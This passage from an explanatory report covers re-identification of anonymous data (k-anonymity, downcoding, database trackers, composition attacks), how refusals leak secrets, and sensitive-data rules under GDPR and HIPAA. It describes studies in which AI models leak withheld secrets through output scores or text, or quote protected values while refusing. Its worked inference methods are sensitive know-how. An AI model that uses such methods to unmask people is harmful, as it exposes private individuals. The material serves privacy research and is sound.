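A later experiment shows how uniqueness compares with actual naming. Volunteers in the Personal Genome Project had put health and genetic information online, and 579 of them had included their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that Sweeney's team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of those names, counting nicknames as correct. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page by Sweeney's group, gives the range as 84–97%. The 42% named is well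 below Golle's 63% for uniqueness, so the objectors are right that uniqueness overstates the danger. But the names the team found were nearly always right. Gaps in the sources protected people mainly by leaving the team with no name for them, rather than with a wrong one, and each new source weakens that protection.

Success in a small experiment may also not carry over to a large population. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) show how to forecast the share of correct matches as the population grows. Their method starts from anonymity sets, which are groups of people who share the same details. In a set of four, a searcher has a 25% chance of picking the right person, and averaging these chances over everyone gives the share of correct matches. As the population grows, the sets get larger and the share falls.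 The shape of this decline depends on two numbers, which describe how much information the details carry on average and how many rare combinations there are.

With these two numbers, the researchers can extend a curve from small tests to larger ones. For example, a method that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 should be right only about 21% of the time among 10,000. They checked the law against 476 curves, including some for face recognition and writing style. Their forecasts for populations ten times larger than those measured were typically off by about five percentage points.

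Some identification methods lose much less accuracy than others as the population grows. Rocher and colleagues report that identification from location traces and images has stayed accurate in large populations, whereas identification from writing style or phone app use has not. *Expanding the attack surface* describes an attack that matches people by patterns in their movements or grocery shopping, and the attack's accuracy fell only slowly as the number of people grew. How much protection people get from noise and large populations therefore depends heavily on what they have revealed.

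The objection is strongest when a stranger has a hospital file and an incomplete list of names, and weaker in a small town. Barth-Jones accepts that someone who personally knows a small or isolated population may be able to list its members almost perfectly. For example, a receptionist at one of the town's veterinary practices might know all 20 veterinary nurses, and which of them has twins, without needing a voter roll.

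Data custodians can also restrict who sees the data. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* notes that researchers have described no further ways to re-identify patients where a secure system strictly controls access and prevents linking to other data. A hospital can provide such a system, but someone who posts on a public forum cannot, because anyone can copy the post and compare it with other information they find.

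### Adding quasi-identifiers to the list

Category rules could prevent more re-identification if they covered a longer list of details, such as exact dates of birth. Golle found that 63.3% of Americans have a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. The figure falls to 4.2% with only the month and year of birth, and to 0.2% with only the year. Replacing one exact detail with a vaguer one thus removes nearly all the uniqueness, and the US rules for health data, known as HIPAA, rely partly on this effect.

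It is hard to decide which other details to list as sensitive. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Sweeney explains that any unique combination of details, demographic or not, can re-identify someone if it appears in both an anonymous dataset and one with names. Even a very common detail can be revealing where few people share it. Hardly anyone would list being under 65 as sensitive, but Sweeney's paper mentions a Chicago ZIP code, mainly a retirement community, where that detail narrows the search to fewer than 12 residents.

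The standard way to handle quasi-identifiers in a table is *k-anonymity*. The publisher decides which columns an outsider might already know, then makes the values in those columns vaguer, or deletes them, until every remaining combination appears in at least k records. The invented table below covers four patients, with k = 2. The publisher releases only the last three columns.

| Exact job | Exact age | Job as released | Age as released | Illness |
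|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinary nurse | 34 | Care work | 30–39 | Lupus |
| Dental nurse | 38 | Care work | 30–39 | Asthma |
| Bus driver | 52 | Transport | 50–59 | Diabetes |
| Tram driver | 57 | Transport | 50–59 | Diabetes |

Someone who knows that the veterinary nurse is in the file cannot tell whether the nurse has lupus or asthma. But both transport workers have diabetes, so anyone who knows that the bus driver is in the file learns the driver's diagnosis without working out which of the two records is the driver's. Refinements such as *l-diversity*, which requires some variety of illnesses within each group, address this problem. Two k-anonymous releases about the same people may also identify someone when combined, and this weakness needs a different remedy.

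Narayanan and Shmatikov object to the first step, in which the publisher decides what outsiders might know. In the Netflix data, hundreds of subscribers or more had rated all but the rarest films, so no single film looks like a quasi-identifier. But each film that a searcher knows the target rated rules out some candidates, and a handful rules out nearly all of them. These films differ from target to target, since one subscriber might talk about a documentary at work and another might review a horror film on a blog. A detail therefore becomes an identifier when somebody knows it, and only for the person they know it about. The publisher can't tell in advance which details these will be, because that depends on what the searcher knows.

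The publisher could treat every column as a quasi-identifier, which may be practical for a table with four columns. With film ratings, the publisher would have to alter the data until each subscriber's whole history matched at least one other, and most subscribers had no close match to begin with. That would leave contestants little to study. Narayanan and Shmatikov conclude that k-anonymity fails completely on data of this kind.

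Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, shows that even this drastic response may not be enough. The table can illustrate how. Suppose the publisher may use five-year or ten-year age bands and always picks the narrowest that works. If both care workers were aged 30–34, or both were 35–39, the table would show that five-year band. Since it shows 30–39, one of them must be under 35 and the other 35 or over. A reader who knows the publisher's method can therefore recover detail the publisher meant to remove, and "the care worker under 35" now describes exactly one person in the file.

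Cohen calls the recovery of such detail *downcoding*. Cohen proved that every method in this family is vulnerable to it if the method replaces values with broader ones from a fixed hierarchy and makes them no broader than necessary. The result holds even if the publisher treats every column as a quasi-identifier, and it also covers l-diversity. Cohen then used downcoding to build attacks that single out individuals, which are meant to show that data are not anonymous under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. A separate, practical attack worked on a real dataset. The proofs show that such methods can fail, but not how often an ordinary hospital table would reveal someone's identity.

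The publisher of a table has all the records and can at least count how many people share each combination of details. An AI model asked about the staff of a veterinary practice can't do this, because it doesn't have the forum post or the number of local nurses with twins. Even a list of sensitive data types long enough to cover jobs and family details might leave out beekeeping, which alone would narrow the search for the post's writer a hundredfold.

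## Why safe answers can add up, and what a refusal gives away

A clinic has two doctors, a cancer specialist and a general practitioner. Each week they toss a coin to decide who works on Monday and who works on Tuesday. An office worker went to the clinic last week, and a colleague wonders whether it was to see the specialist. As far as the colleague knows, the chance is 50%. The two possible schedules and two possible doctors make four equally likely cases.

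| Specialist's day | Worker's day | Did the worker see the specialist? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Monday | Yes |
| Monday | Tuesday | No |
| Tuesday | Monday | No |
| Tuesday | Tuesday | Yes |

If the colleague learns only that the worker went on Monday, one "yes" case and one "no" case remain, so the chance is still 50%. Learning only that the specialist was in on Monday also leaves it at 50%. With both facts, the colleague knows the answer.

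The clinic example is harder for a category rule to handle than the veterinary nurse's forum post. Every detail in that post reduced the number of candidates, and a careful checker could have noticed that the job alone provided ten bits of identifying information. In the clinic example, a checker who examined either fact alone would correctly find that it reveals nothing about the worker's health, even if the checker knew everything about the clinic.

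### Adding up information

*Mutual information*, written I(S; A), is the number of bits by which an answer A reduces, on average, someone's uncertainty about a secret S. A yes-or-no secret with even odds carries one bit of uncertainty. In the clinic, I(S; A) is zero for either fact. The total for two answers follows the *chain rule*, in which the vertical bar means "given":

I(S; A₁, A₂) = I(S; A₁) + I(S; A₂ | A₁)

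Together, two answers reveal what the first reveals, plus what the second reveals to someone who already has the first. For the clinic, the sum is 0 + 1 = 1 bit, which is the whole secret. A longer conversation adds one term per answer, each conditional on all the answers before it:

I(S; A₁, …, Aₙ) = I(S; A₁) + I(S; A₂ | A₁) + … + I(S; Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

A check of single answers can at best measure I(S; A₂), but the total depends on I(S; A₂ | A₁). The first can be zero while the second is as large as the secret. So a developer cannot bound the total by limiting what each answer reveals, since even a limit of zero would let both facts about the clinic through. Checking answers in pairs would not be enough either, because cryptographers can split a key into n pieces so that any n − 1 reveal nothing and all n reveal the key.

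Checking details separately can also overstate how much they reveal together. If two forum posts both mention that the writer is a veterinary nurse, the second mention adds nothing, so a checker who counted ten bits for each would overcount by ten bits.

Limiting what each step reveals can also limit the total revealed, under certain conditions. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives such a limit for a chain of AI agents in which each agent passes its output to the next. The proof assumes that each agent holds its own secret and that these secrets are statistically independent. That assumption doesn't fit the clinic case, or most cases of re-identification, because a single secret is spread across multiple answers.

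The experiments in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* are set up much like the clinic example. One agent holds a table that matches customer numbers to names, and another holds one that matches customer numbers to products. Neither table shows who bought what, but anyone who gets answers from both agents can work it out. Lahjouji and Colaco consider composition the kind of disclosure that controls on single steps address least.

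The mathematics shows that checking answers one at a time cannot guarantee privacy, but it doesn't show that such checks usually fail. The two facts in the clinic example were chosen to fit together, while most pairs of facts about rotas and days off reveal nothing about anyone.

### Forty years of the same problem in databases

Managers of statistical databases faced this problem long before chatbots existed. These databases answer questions about groups, such as the average salary in a department, but must keep individual records secret. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that this is difficult because innocuous statistics contain "small vestiges" of the data behind them, and someone who correlates enough statistics can recover a person's details.

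Refusing questions about very small groups almost never works as a precaution, as Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed in *The Tracker*. Their example is a database of 12 people at an invented university college, including Dodd, the only female professor of computer science. The database refuses any question about fewer than two people. It also refuses questions about more than ten, because otherwise someone could ask for the total of all salaries, then for the total without Dodd's, and subtract to find hers.

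The five women in the college earn $90,000 in total, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000. Both groups are large enough for the database to give both totals, and the difference is Dodd's salary of $15,000.

This calculation uses a group chosen to fit Dodd. The paper's more powerful result is the *general tracker*, a single group G that works against everyone in the database. If the smallest permitted group has k members out of n, then G can be any group with between 2k and n − 2k members, such as the college's seven men. For any group C that is too small to ask about,

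total(C) = total(C or G) + total(C or not G) − total(everyone)

Together, the first two totals on the right count each member of C twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C. For Dodd, this gives 119 + 90 − 194 = 15, in thousands of dollars.

A stricter minimum could rule out general trackers, but only if the database refused every question about less than a quarter of its records. Denning and colleagues conclude that such severe limits would make the database useless for statistics and still not secure it. The rule on group size already made finer distinctions than a category rule, since it was based on how many people each answer covered, but it failed because it was applied to each answer separately.

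The subtraction works only with accurate totals, but Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that small errors give little protection. Suppose a database holds a yes-or-no secret about each of n people and will report how many people in any group have a "yes", with an error of at most E.

1. The attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for any list of yeses and noes that agrees with every answer to within E.
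2. Consider the people whom this list wrongly marks "no". The list puts the number of yeses among them at zero, while the true number is the size of the group.
3. Both numbers are within E of the database's answer, so they differ by at most 2E. The group therefore has at most 2E members.
4. The same reasoning applies to the people whom the list wrongly marks "yes", so the list is wrong about at most 4E people.

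With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 of the secrets right. Nobody could ask about every possible group of these people, because there are 2^1000 groups. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that a manageable number of questions about random groups is enough if the errors stay well below √n (about 32 in this example). In *Research highlights*, a blog post about attacks on statistics, Ted states the general lesson that anyone who publishes many reasonably accurate statistics about a dataset allows an attacker to reconstruct part of it.

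The theorem gives reason to doubt that answers will be safe just because each is a little vague. However, it does not apply directly to a chat model, which has no table of secrets to count.

In both of these results, one system gives all the answers and could in principle keep track of them. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, removed that possibility. In their example, two hospitals in the same city each publish a k-anonymous table of patients, one with k = 4 and the other with k = 6. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, knows her postcode, and knows that she recently visited both hospitals. These are the illnesses in the two groups that she could belong to:

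| Hospital | Patients in Alice's group | Illnesses in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (two patients) |
| Second | 6 | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (two patients), cancer (two patients) |

The first table leaves three possible illnesses and the second leaves four. Only AIDS is in both, so the employer learns why Alice went.

The attack needs tables that list exact illnesses and let an outsider tell which group a person falls into. Ganta and colleagues found that both properties are widespread. They tested the attack on two census databases and confirmed that it also works against refinements of k-anonymity such as l-diversity. The designers of those methods had not meant them for independent releases about the same people, so Ganta and colleagues did not call this a flaw. But they warned that it was becoming harder to keep track of every organisation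 that publishes data about a person.

Neither hospital could have found the problem by inspecting its own table, just as neither the orchestra nor the newspaper could have foreseen that their pages would together identify the blogging nurse. Ganta and colleagues also proved that some methods based on random noise, including differential privacy, still protect privacy when someone combines releases.

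### What a refusal reveals

A system that tracks its earlier answers could refuse the one that would complete the picture. Unfortunately, the refusal can complete it instead.

Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim gave an example in "Simulatable Auditing", a 2005 conference paper. A system holds three secret numbers, all different. Someone asks for the largest, and the system answers 9. The person then asks for the larger of the first two. If that is also 9, the answer is harmless, because either of the two could be the 9. If it is less than 9, answering would reveal that the third number is 9, so the system refuses. The person can then work out from the refusal that the third number is 9.

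The journal version has a blunter title, *Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013). Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, include a case in which refusing a question about two people exposes a third. Each person has a secret number between 0 and 100, and the system refuses any answer that would narrow someone's number to a small range. It refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, so both must be close to 0 or both close to 100, since any other sum would leave a wide range for each. It then gives the sum of the second and third numbers as 50. The second number can't be close to 100, so it is close to 0, and the third is close to 50.

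Kenthapadi reports in *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* that attackers could have used some earlier auditing systems to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

The remedy is to decide whether to refuse without looking at the secret. A system is *simulatable* if someone who knows only the earlier questions and answers and the new question could predict whether it will refuse. People then learn nothing from a refusal that they could not have worked out themselves. In the example with three numbers, the system must refuse to give the larger of the first two even when it is 9, because, judging by the earlier answer alone, the third number could be the 9.

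The simulatable system withholds some useful answers. If the 9 is equally likely to be in any of the three positions, answering would have been harmless two times out of three. The system refuses every time, so two thirds of its refusals serve only to keep the other third from revealing where the 9 is.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes instead to take into account what each refusal has revealed when judging later questions. This should allow more answers, but it requires an assumption about how people will interpret the refusals.

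The problem carries over to a chat model that declines only when the truth is sensitive. Suppose a company gives a model access to its staff records, and someone asks whether a certain employee has epilepsy. If the model says "no" when the records say no and declines when they say yes, a refusal means yes. Random refusals blur this signal without removing it. If 2% of employees have epilepsy, and the model declines for all of them and for 5% of the others, then after a refusal the chance that the employee has epilepsy is

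0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29%

The chance stays at 2% only if the model declines equally often whatever the truth is. The simplest way to do this is to decline every question about a colleague's health, including one from someone who needs to know what a new employee can safely eat before ordering lunch.

Plain category rules are good at keeping refusals from giving information away. A model that refuses every request for a private person's home address makes the same decision whatever the address is, so its refusal reveals nothing about where the person lives. By contrast, a filter that blocks replies because they contain a diagnosis can reveal that there is one. Similarly, if a model knows who wrote the nurse's blog, answers "no" when asked about six of the viola players and declines to comment on the seventh, its refusal suggests that the seventh is the author.

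Inference-based protections have the same problem. The slide deck *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* describes a system that models what the person asking believes about someone's age. The system refuses to answer if the answer would lead that person to give the true age a probability above 15%. If only one age would cross that threshold, the refusal reveals that age. The slides' solution is to refuse if any possible age would cross it, which again means refusing some harmless questions.

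### Models that withhold and still leak

*TUPLE-Bench* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested refusals in *typed decision models*, which choose from a fixed list of options and score each one. In one invented case, a dispatcher is allowed to know that a parcel was late, but not whether the cause was a missed transfer or a sorting backlog. The model received a confidential report that pointed to the cause, a list of 16 possible causes, and an additional option, "withhold". It was told to withhold if the dispatcher was not allowed to know.

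The researchers then ignored the score for "withhold" and checked which cause had the highest remaining score. Random guessing would find the right cause about 6% of the time. For the eight models that ever withheld, the top remaining score identified the right cause in 88% to almost 100% of the cases where the model had withheld it. A model called Sage followed the instruction in 99% of cases, and its scores revealed the right cause in 98% of those. The ninth model never withheld and chose the correct cause 97% of the time.

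This is a severe test, because the true cause was among the options and the scores were visible. Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which models chose only among four broad categories that the dispatcher was allowed to know, such as delay or damage. An attacker then guessed which of two specific causes was the real one. The attacker was right 51–58% of the time when given only the chosen category, barely better than chance, and 63–75% of the time when given the full output with scores.

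Part of this leak was avoidable. On three models, the researchers replaced the scores with standardised ones that led to the same business decisions at the same cost. This cut the share of correct guesses by 10 to 25 percentage points, bringing it down to 51–52% for two of the models. All the secrets were invented causes of operational faults, not facts about people, so the percentages don't predict how often a real system would expose someone. They do show that counting refusals can be a poor measure of how well a system keeps secrets.

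Chat models usually return text without scores, but text can also carry traces of a secret. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models received a secret word and wrote a short story without revealing it. The word never appeared in any story, but most models avoided it so thoroughly that their stories resembled it less than an unrelated story did, which is itself a clue. Telling a model to focus on a different word helped somewhat. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a model's ordinary output carries some information about a secret it has correctly refused to reveal.

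Models can also leak protected values directly. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 adversarial trials in which the model already had a protected value in its context. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 of them, and in 27 of those 52 the model quoted it while refusing the request. Three of the nine model set-ups never leaked, so this mistake at least seems fixable.

In all these experiments, the model has secret information to withhold, whereas a model answering a question about ferries has none.

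### Keeping a history

To avoid judging each answer in isolation, a model could keep a history of what it has told each user. *Secure Databases* (1979) objected that access controls "have no notion of a history of information already given out". With a history, the checker can estimate the conditional terms in the chain rule as well as the separate ones. This is practical within a single conversation. For example, a model that had just told the colleague which day the worker went to the clinic could decline to look up the specialist's rota.

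However, the relevant history is everything the user knows, not just what one model has told them. If K is that knowledge, the relevant measure is I(S; A | K). Suppose a notice on the clinic's door gives the specialist's days. A colleague who has read it needs only one more fact, and a model could not detect that risk even from a perfect record of the conversation.

Even general knowledge can make the difference. Shmatikov gives three sums that involve four unknowns:

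x + y + w = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

If the unknowns can be any numbers, there are infinitely many solutions and nobody's value is exposed. If each unknown records whether a person has an illness, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the only solution is that w and z have it and x and y don't. Whether the three answers are safe therefore depends on whether the reader knows what kind of data they describe.

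Users can also spread their questions across several accounts or several companies' models, or compare notes with a friend. Companies could pool their histories, but that would create a record of what everyone has asked and about whom, a worse privacy problem than many of those it would prevent. The pooled histories would also leave out anything a user learned offline, such as from a notice on a clinic's door.

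A cautious developer could instead assume that every user already knows everything except the fact they are asking for. The system would then be safe whatever the user had already learned, and its refusals would not depend on who was asking. But almost any fact is the last one somebody needs to identify a person, so the model would have to refuse to give out the clinic's rota, the ferry timetable and the names of an orchestra's viola players. Keeping a history of each user's questions avoids most of these refusals, but it protects only against people who ask all their questions in one place.

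## Lists of sensitive data in law and their critics

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lists sensitive data types much like those that AI developers use. Scholars and judges have argued for years about what the list can protect. The GDPR deals with re-identification separately, through a test of whether someone could identify a person.

### The list and the test

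Article 9 of the GDPR lists the *special categories*: data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, plus genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Organisations may not process such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as when the person explicitly consents or the data is needed for medical care.

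The GDPR applies only to information about an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, a person is identifiable if the organisation or anyone else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. If no such means would identify anyone, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

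The nurse's blog posts about the ferry, viola and pastry get no extra protection because those subjects are not on the Article 9 list. Under Recital 26, the same posts are very probably personal data, since a reader with a search engine could work out who wrote them in an evening. They might not be personal data if the orchestra had never put its programmes online, even if the blog's text were the same.

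Category refusals by AI models resemble Article 9 in that they depend on what a piece of data is about, not on whom it could single out. The lists differ, though, since OpenAI's worked examples deal mostly with contact details and account numbers, which Article 9 doesn't mention.

A list like Article 9's covers only a small part of what people reveal about themselves. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They had a language model sort about 429,000 messages containing personal information into 20 types. The types that roughly match Article 9, such as health, religion and political views, made up about 14% of these messages. Another 12% were about mood and personality, some of which might count as health data. Jobs, education, lifestyle and habits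 accounted for 44%, and these are the details a searcher would use to find the nurse.

The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so a reader who works out the nurse's name and tells nobody probably doesn't violate it. The exemption doesn't cover a company that provides the means for that activity, which could include the company whose AI model identified the nurse.

### How judges widened the list

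Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" certain facts. The EU Court of Justice has interpreted this to include facts that someone has to deduce from the data.

In Lithuania, heads of publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The director of one such body, known in the case as OT, did not file a declaration. A partner's name is not on the Article 9 list, but next to the director's name it usually shows whether the couple are of the same sex. In 2022 the Court held in *OT* (C-184/20) that publishing the partner's name therefore counts as processing data about sexual orientation.

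The Court applied the same reasoning to web browsing in *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21) in 2023. Meta linked people's Facebook accounts to their visits to other websites and apps, which could include a gay dating site or a political party's page. The Court held that Article 9 applies if this linking can reveal information in a listed category, even if the information is false and Meta never wanted to know it. If a company collects sensitive and harmless data in one batch and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole batch under the prohibition.

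*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided in 2024, concerned a German pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, thought the orders were not health data because customers might have been buying for a relative, which made any conclusion about their own health too uncertain. The Court disagreed and held that an order is health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer.

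After these rulings, the nurse's posts about glucose tablets and counting carbohydrates are very likely health data, although they never mention diabetes. Authorship of a blog is not on the list. Even under the Court's wide reading, Article 9 covers the link between an anonymous author's name and their blog only if the author has written about their health, beliefs or another listed subject.

### The critics

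Many US laws list the identifying data that an organisation must remove before it shares a file. The best-known criticism of these lists is "Broken Promises of Privacy", a 2010 article by the American law professor Paul Ohm. Ohm drew on the Netflix and Weld cases and compared the search for a complete list to whack-a-mole, in which a new mole pops up for each one the player hits. He also argued that each re-identification makes others easier, because someone who links two files learns more about the people in them and can use that to link a third. Ohm concluded that lawmakers should stop asking whether data are of an identifying type and should instead consider who will receive the data, how much there is, and who would have a motive to misuse it.

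Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt made a different complaint in "A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (2019). As Zaman and Garimella summarise it, people have rights over the data organisations collect about them, but very little protection against what organisations infer from those data. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed that organisations be required to justify high-risk inferences in advance, by showing that the data are an acceptable basis for the conclusion and that the method is reliable. People could then challenge the result. The later rulings on Article 9 address part of this complaint, since a deduced illness now counts as health data, but they don't give people a right to sound inferences.

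As the list of sensitive data grows, its limits become harder to define. In "The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data" (2021), Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri compared two ways of reading it. The contextual reading treats data as sensitive if someone could infer sensitive information from them in the circumstances, and the purposive reading does so if the organisation is trying to find out such information. The contextual reading could make almost all data sensitive as analysis improves, while an organisation could escape the purposive reading by denying that it had such an aim. Quinn and Malgieri suggested giving more weight to purpose and keeping context as a backstop for sensitive inferences that are reasonably foreseeable. Two years later, the *Meta Platforms* judgment took the opposite approach and made the company's aim irrelevant.

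In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) concludes that lawmakers should abandon sensitive data as a legal category. The argument can be put as a dilemma. If the law covers only data that state a sensitive fact outright, a company can avoid it by inferring customers' illnesses from their shopping records. If the law also covers data that allow such inferences, Solove argues, modern analytics make all personal data likely to count as sensitive, so the category would no longer set any data apart.

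Weak signals add up, which is a problem for one possible defence of Article 9, that inference is a matter of degree and the law can set a threshold. Suppose 2% of people have a certain illness, and they are three times as likely as others to buy a particular tea. Someone who buys the tea has about a 6% chance of having the illness, which hardly reveals it. Five independent signals of this strength multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, raising the chance to about 83%. A threshold for single items would let all five through, just as a check on single answers lets through both facts about the clinic's rota.

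Whether "all personal data" is an exaggeration depends on how well real systems combine such signals. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users openly stated facts such as their age or religion, then had a language model guess the religion of 212 Indian users from the rest. It scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. If 80% of these users were Hindu, as in India as a whole, guessing "Hindu" every time would also have scored 0.71. With the same people's YouTube searches, the model scored 0.83. So some everyday records reveal religion, while others may add little to what anyone would assume.

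Solove wants to replace lists with protection in proportion to the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring data. This would suit re-identification better than Article 9 does, because naming an anonymous blogger can do great harm without involving any listed type of data. But someone has to estimate the harm beforehand. A hospital planning to release a file can spend months on the estimate, whereas an AI model has to make it in a few seconds from only a question, such as one about viola players.

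### What the list is for

Five years after criticising lists of identifying data, Ohm defended lists of sensitive data. In "Sensitive Information" (2015), Ohm surveyed dozens of laws and found four recurring reasons for listing a type of information: it can lead to harm, the harm is reasonably probable, people tend to share the information in confidence, and the worry about it is widespread. Ohm wanted to extend the lists to newer types, such as precise location. Lawmakers would choose these by threat modelling, a computer security method that starts by considering who might attack and how. The two articles are largely compatible, because the earlier one is about data that identify people and the later one is about data that can harm them.

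Article 9 likewise exists mainly to prevent discrimination, which usually happens to people whose names are known. An employer who won't hire trade unionists already knows the applicant's name. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers recorded religion next to names and addresses, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. A rule against recording religion would have helped, even though the registers would still have identified everyone by name. On this view, the list shouldn't be criticized for failing to stop re-identification, because it was written for a different purpose.

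Lists also make duties clearer. A clinic knows before it collects any diagnoses that it needs one of the ten exceptions. Under a risk test, it would have to predict what others might do with the data, and an organisation that profits from data has an incentive to conclude that the risk is small.

Lists of sensitive data also make enforcement easier. In 2021 Norway's data protection authority fined Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men, 65 million kroner for passing users' data to advertisers without valid consent. The authority treated simply being on the app as data about sexual orientation, so it did not need to prove that anyone had lost a job or been attacked.

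The list has become less clear since the Court widened it. Until 2024, a German pharmacist could not be sure whether an order for a non-prescription medicine counted as health data, and no judgment has set how probable an inference must be for the underlying data to count as sensitive. A narrow list is clear but easy to get round, and widening it to close the gaps makes it more like the risk test it was supposed to make unnecessary.

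### Who can identify whom

The identifiability test has its own difficulty, because one holder of a document may be able to identify its author while another cannot. The Court addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had intervened at Spain's Banco Popular in 2017 and later invited shareholders and creditors to comment. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each author's name with a code that only the Board could match to the name. Several people complained that the Board had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

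The Court held that comments expressing someone's opinion are information about that person. It also held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who has them. The coded comments may be anonymous for Deloitte if it cannot identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking. But the Board's duty to tell commenters which recipients would get their data depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected the comments, and it could identify all of them.

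Language models affect the condition about cross-checking. Suppose a comment mentions a family bakery in Vigo and some shares inherited from an uncle. A consultant in 2017 might have needed days to find the author, and an AI agent might now need minutes. Because available technology counts under Recital 26, the same comment can become personal data without anyone editing it. The test therefore covers more data as tools improve, without the amendment that a list would need. The drawback is that organisations can never be quite sure that the data they hold are anonymous.

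The European Commission tried to settle part of this in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025. As Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains, information would not be personal data for a company that lacks reasonable means to identify the person. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when coded data cease to be personal. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported writing the new definition into law and criticized member states for moving much of the reform into recitals and regulators' guidance.

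The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", and they did not want the Commission deciding what falls outside the law. Member states agreed and deleted the new definition from their first compromise text. The digital-rights group EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

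In April 2026 the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, suggested another route in its note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A new Article 29a would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text, including the reference to means reasonably likely to be used. The European Data Protection Board, in which national regulators sit, would then issue an opinion on when coding prevents others from identifying people. The presidency presents this as a follow-up to *EDPS v SRB*.

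The package also affects Article 9. A draft that leaked before the official proposal would have limited the special categories to data that directly reveal a listed fact, which would have undone *OT*. The Commission dropped that idea and proposed an exception for developing and operating AI systems. The April note narrows the exception to sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally and did not intend to use. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected to an exception for a single technology.

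Member states settled their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data, adds standards for coded data, and allows some use of sensitive data in AI training with safeguards. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that another article in the text would let companies use almost any personal data for AI without consent. Talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament has its own position. In *Ranking* (2026), noyb counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by Parliament's members on the GDPR and online tracking. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's negotiations have paused because of a split in its largest group. Article 9 and Recital 26 remain unchanged for now.

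### A list written against re-identification

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, lets hospitals de-identify records using either a list or a risk test. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) explains that once a hospital has de-identified its records, HIPAA no longer restricts what it does with them. Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert certifies that the risk of re-identification is very small, considering who will receive the data and what else they could reasonably obtain. HIPAA does not define "very small" as a number.

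Safe Harbor is almost the reverse of Article 9, because it removes what identifies people and leaves in what is sensitive about them. This is how it would treat an invented record of the veterinary nurse with lupus:

| Detail | Hospital's record | After Safe Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Full name | Removed |
| Home | Town and five-digit ZIP code | State and first three digits of the ZIP code |
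| Admission | March 12, 2026 | 2026 |
| Age | 34 | 34 |
| Job | Veterinary nurse | Veterinary nurse |
| Family | Twins | Twins |
| Diagnosis | Lupus | Lupus |

Safe Harbor allows the first three digits of a ZIP code only where the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. If this area has 400,000, the same shares as before give an expected ten or so other people who have the patient's job and also have twins. If 1 in 80 people is 34, the expected number who are also the patient's age is only about 0.1.

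Safe Harbor has two provisions for such cases, and neither names a specific type of data. The eighteenth type on its list is "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". Epstein Becker Green's *Erosion of Anonymity* notes that the hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information, alone or in combination, to identify the patient. Government guidance gives the example of a patient whose record describes them as a former president of the state university. But a hospital that has never considered how many local veterinary nurses have twins would have no actual knowledge that those details could identify a patient.

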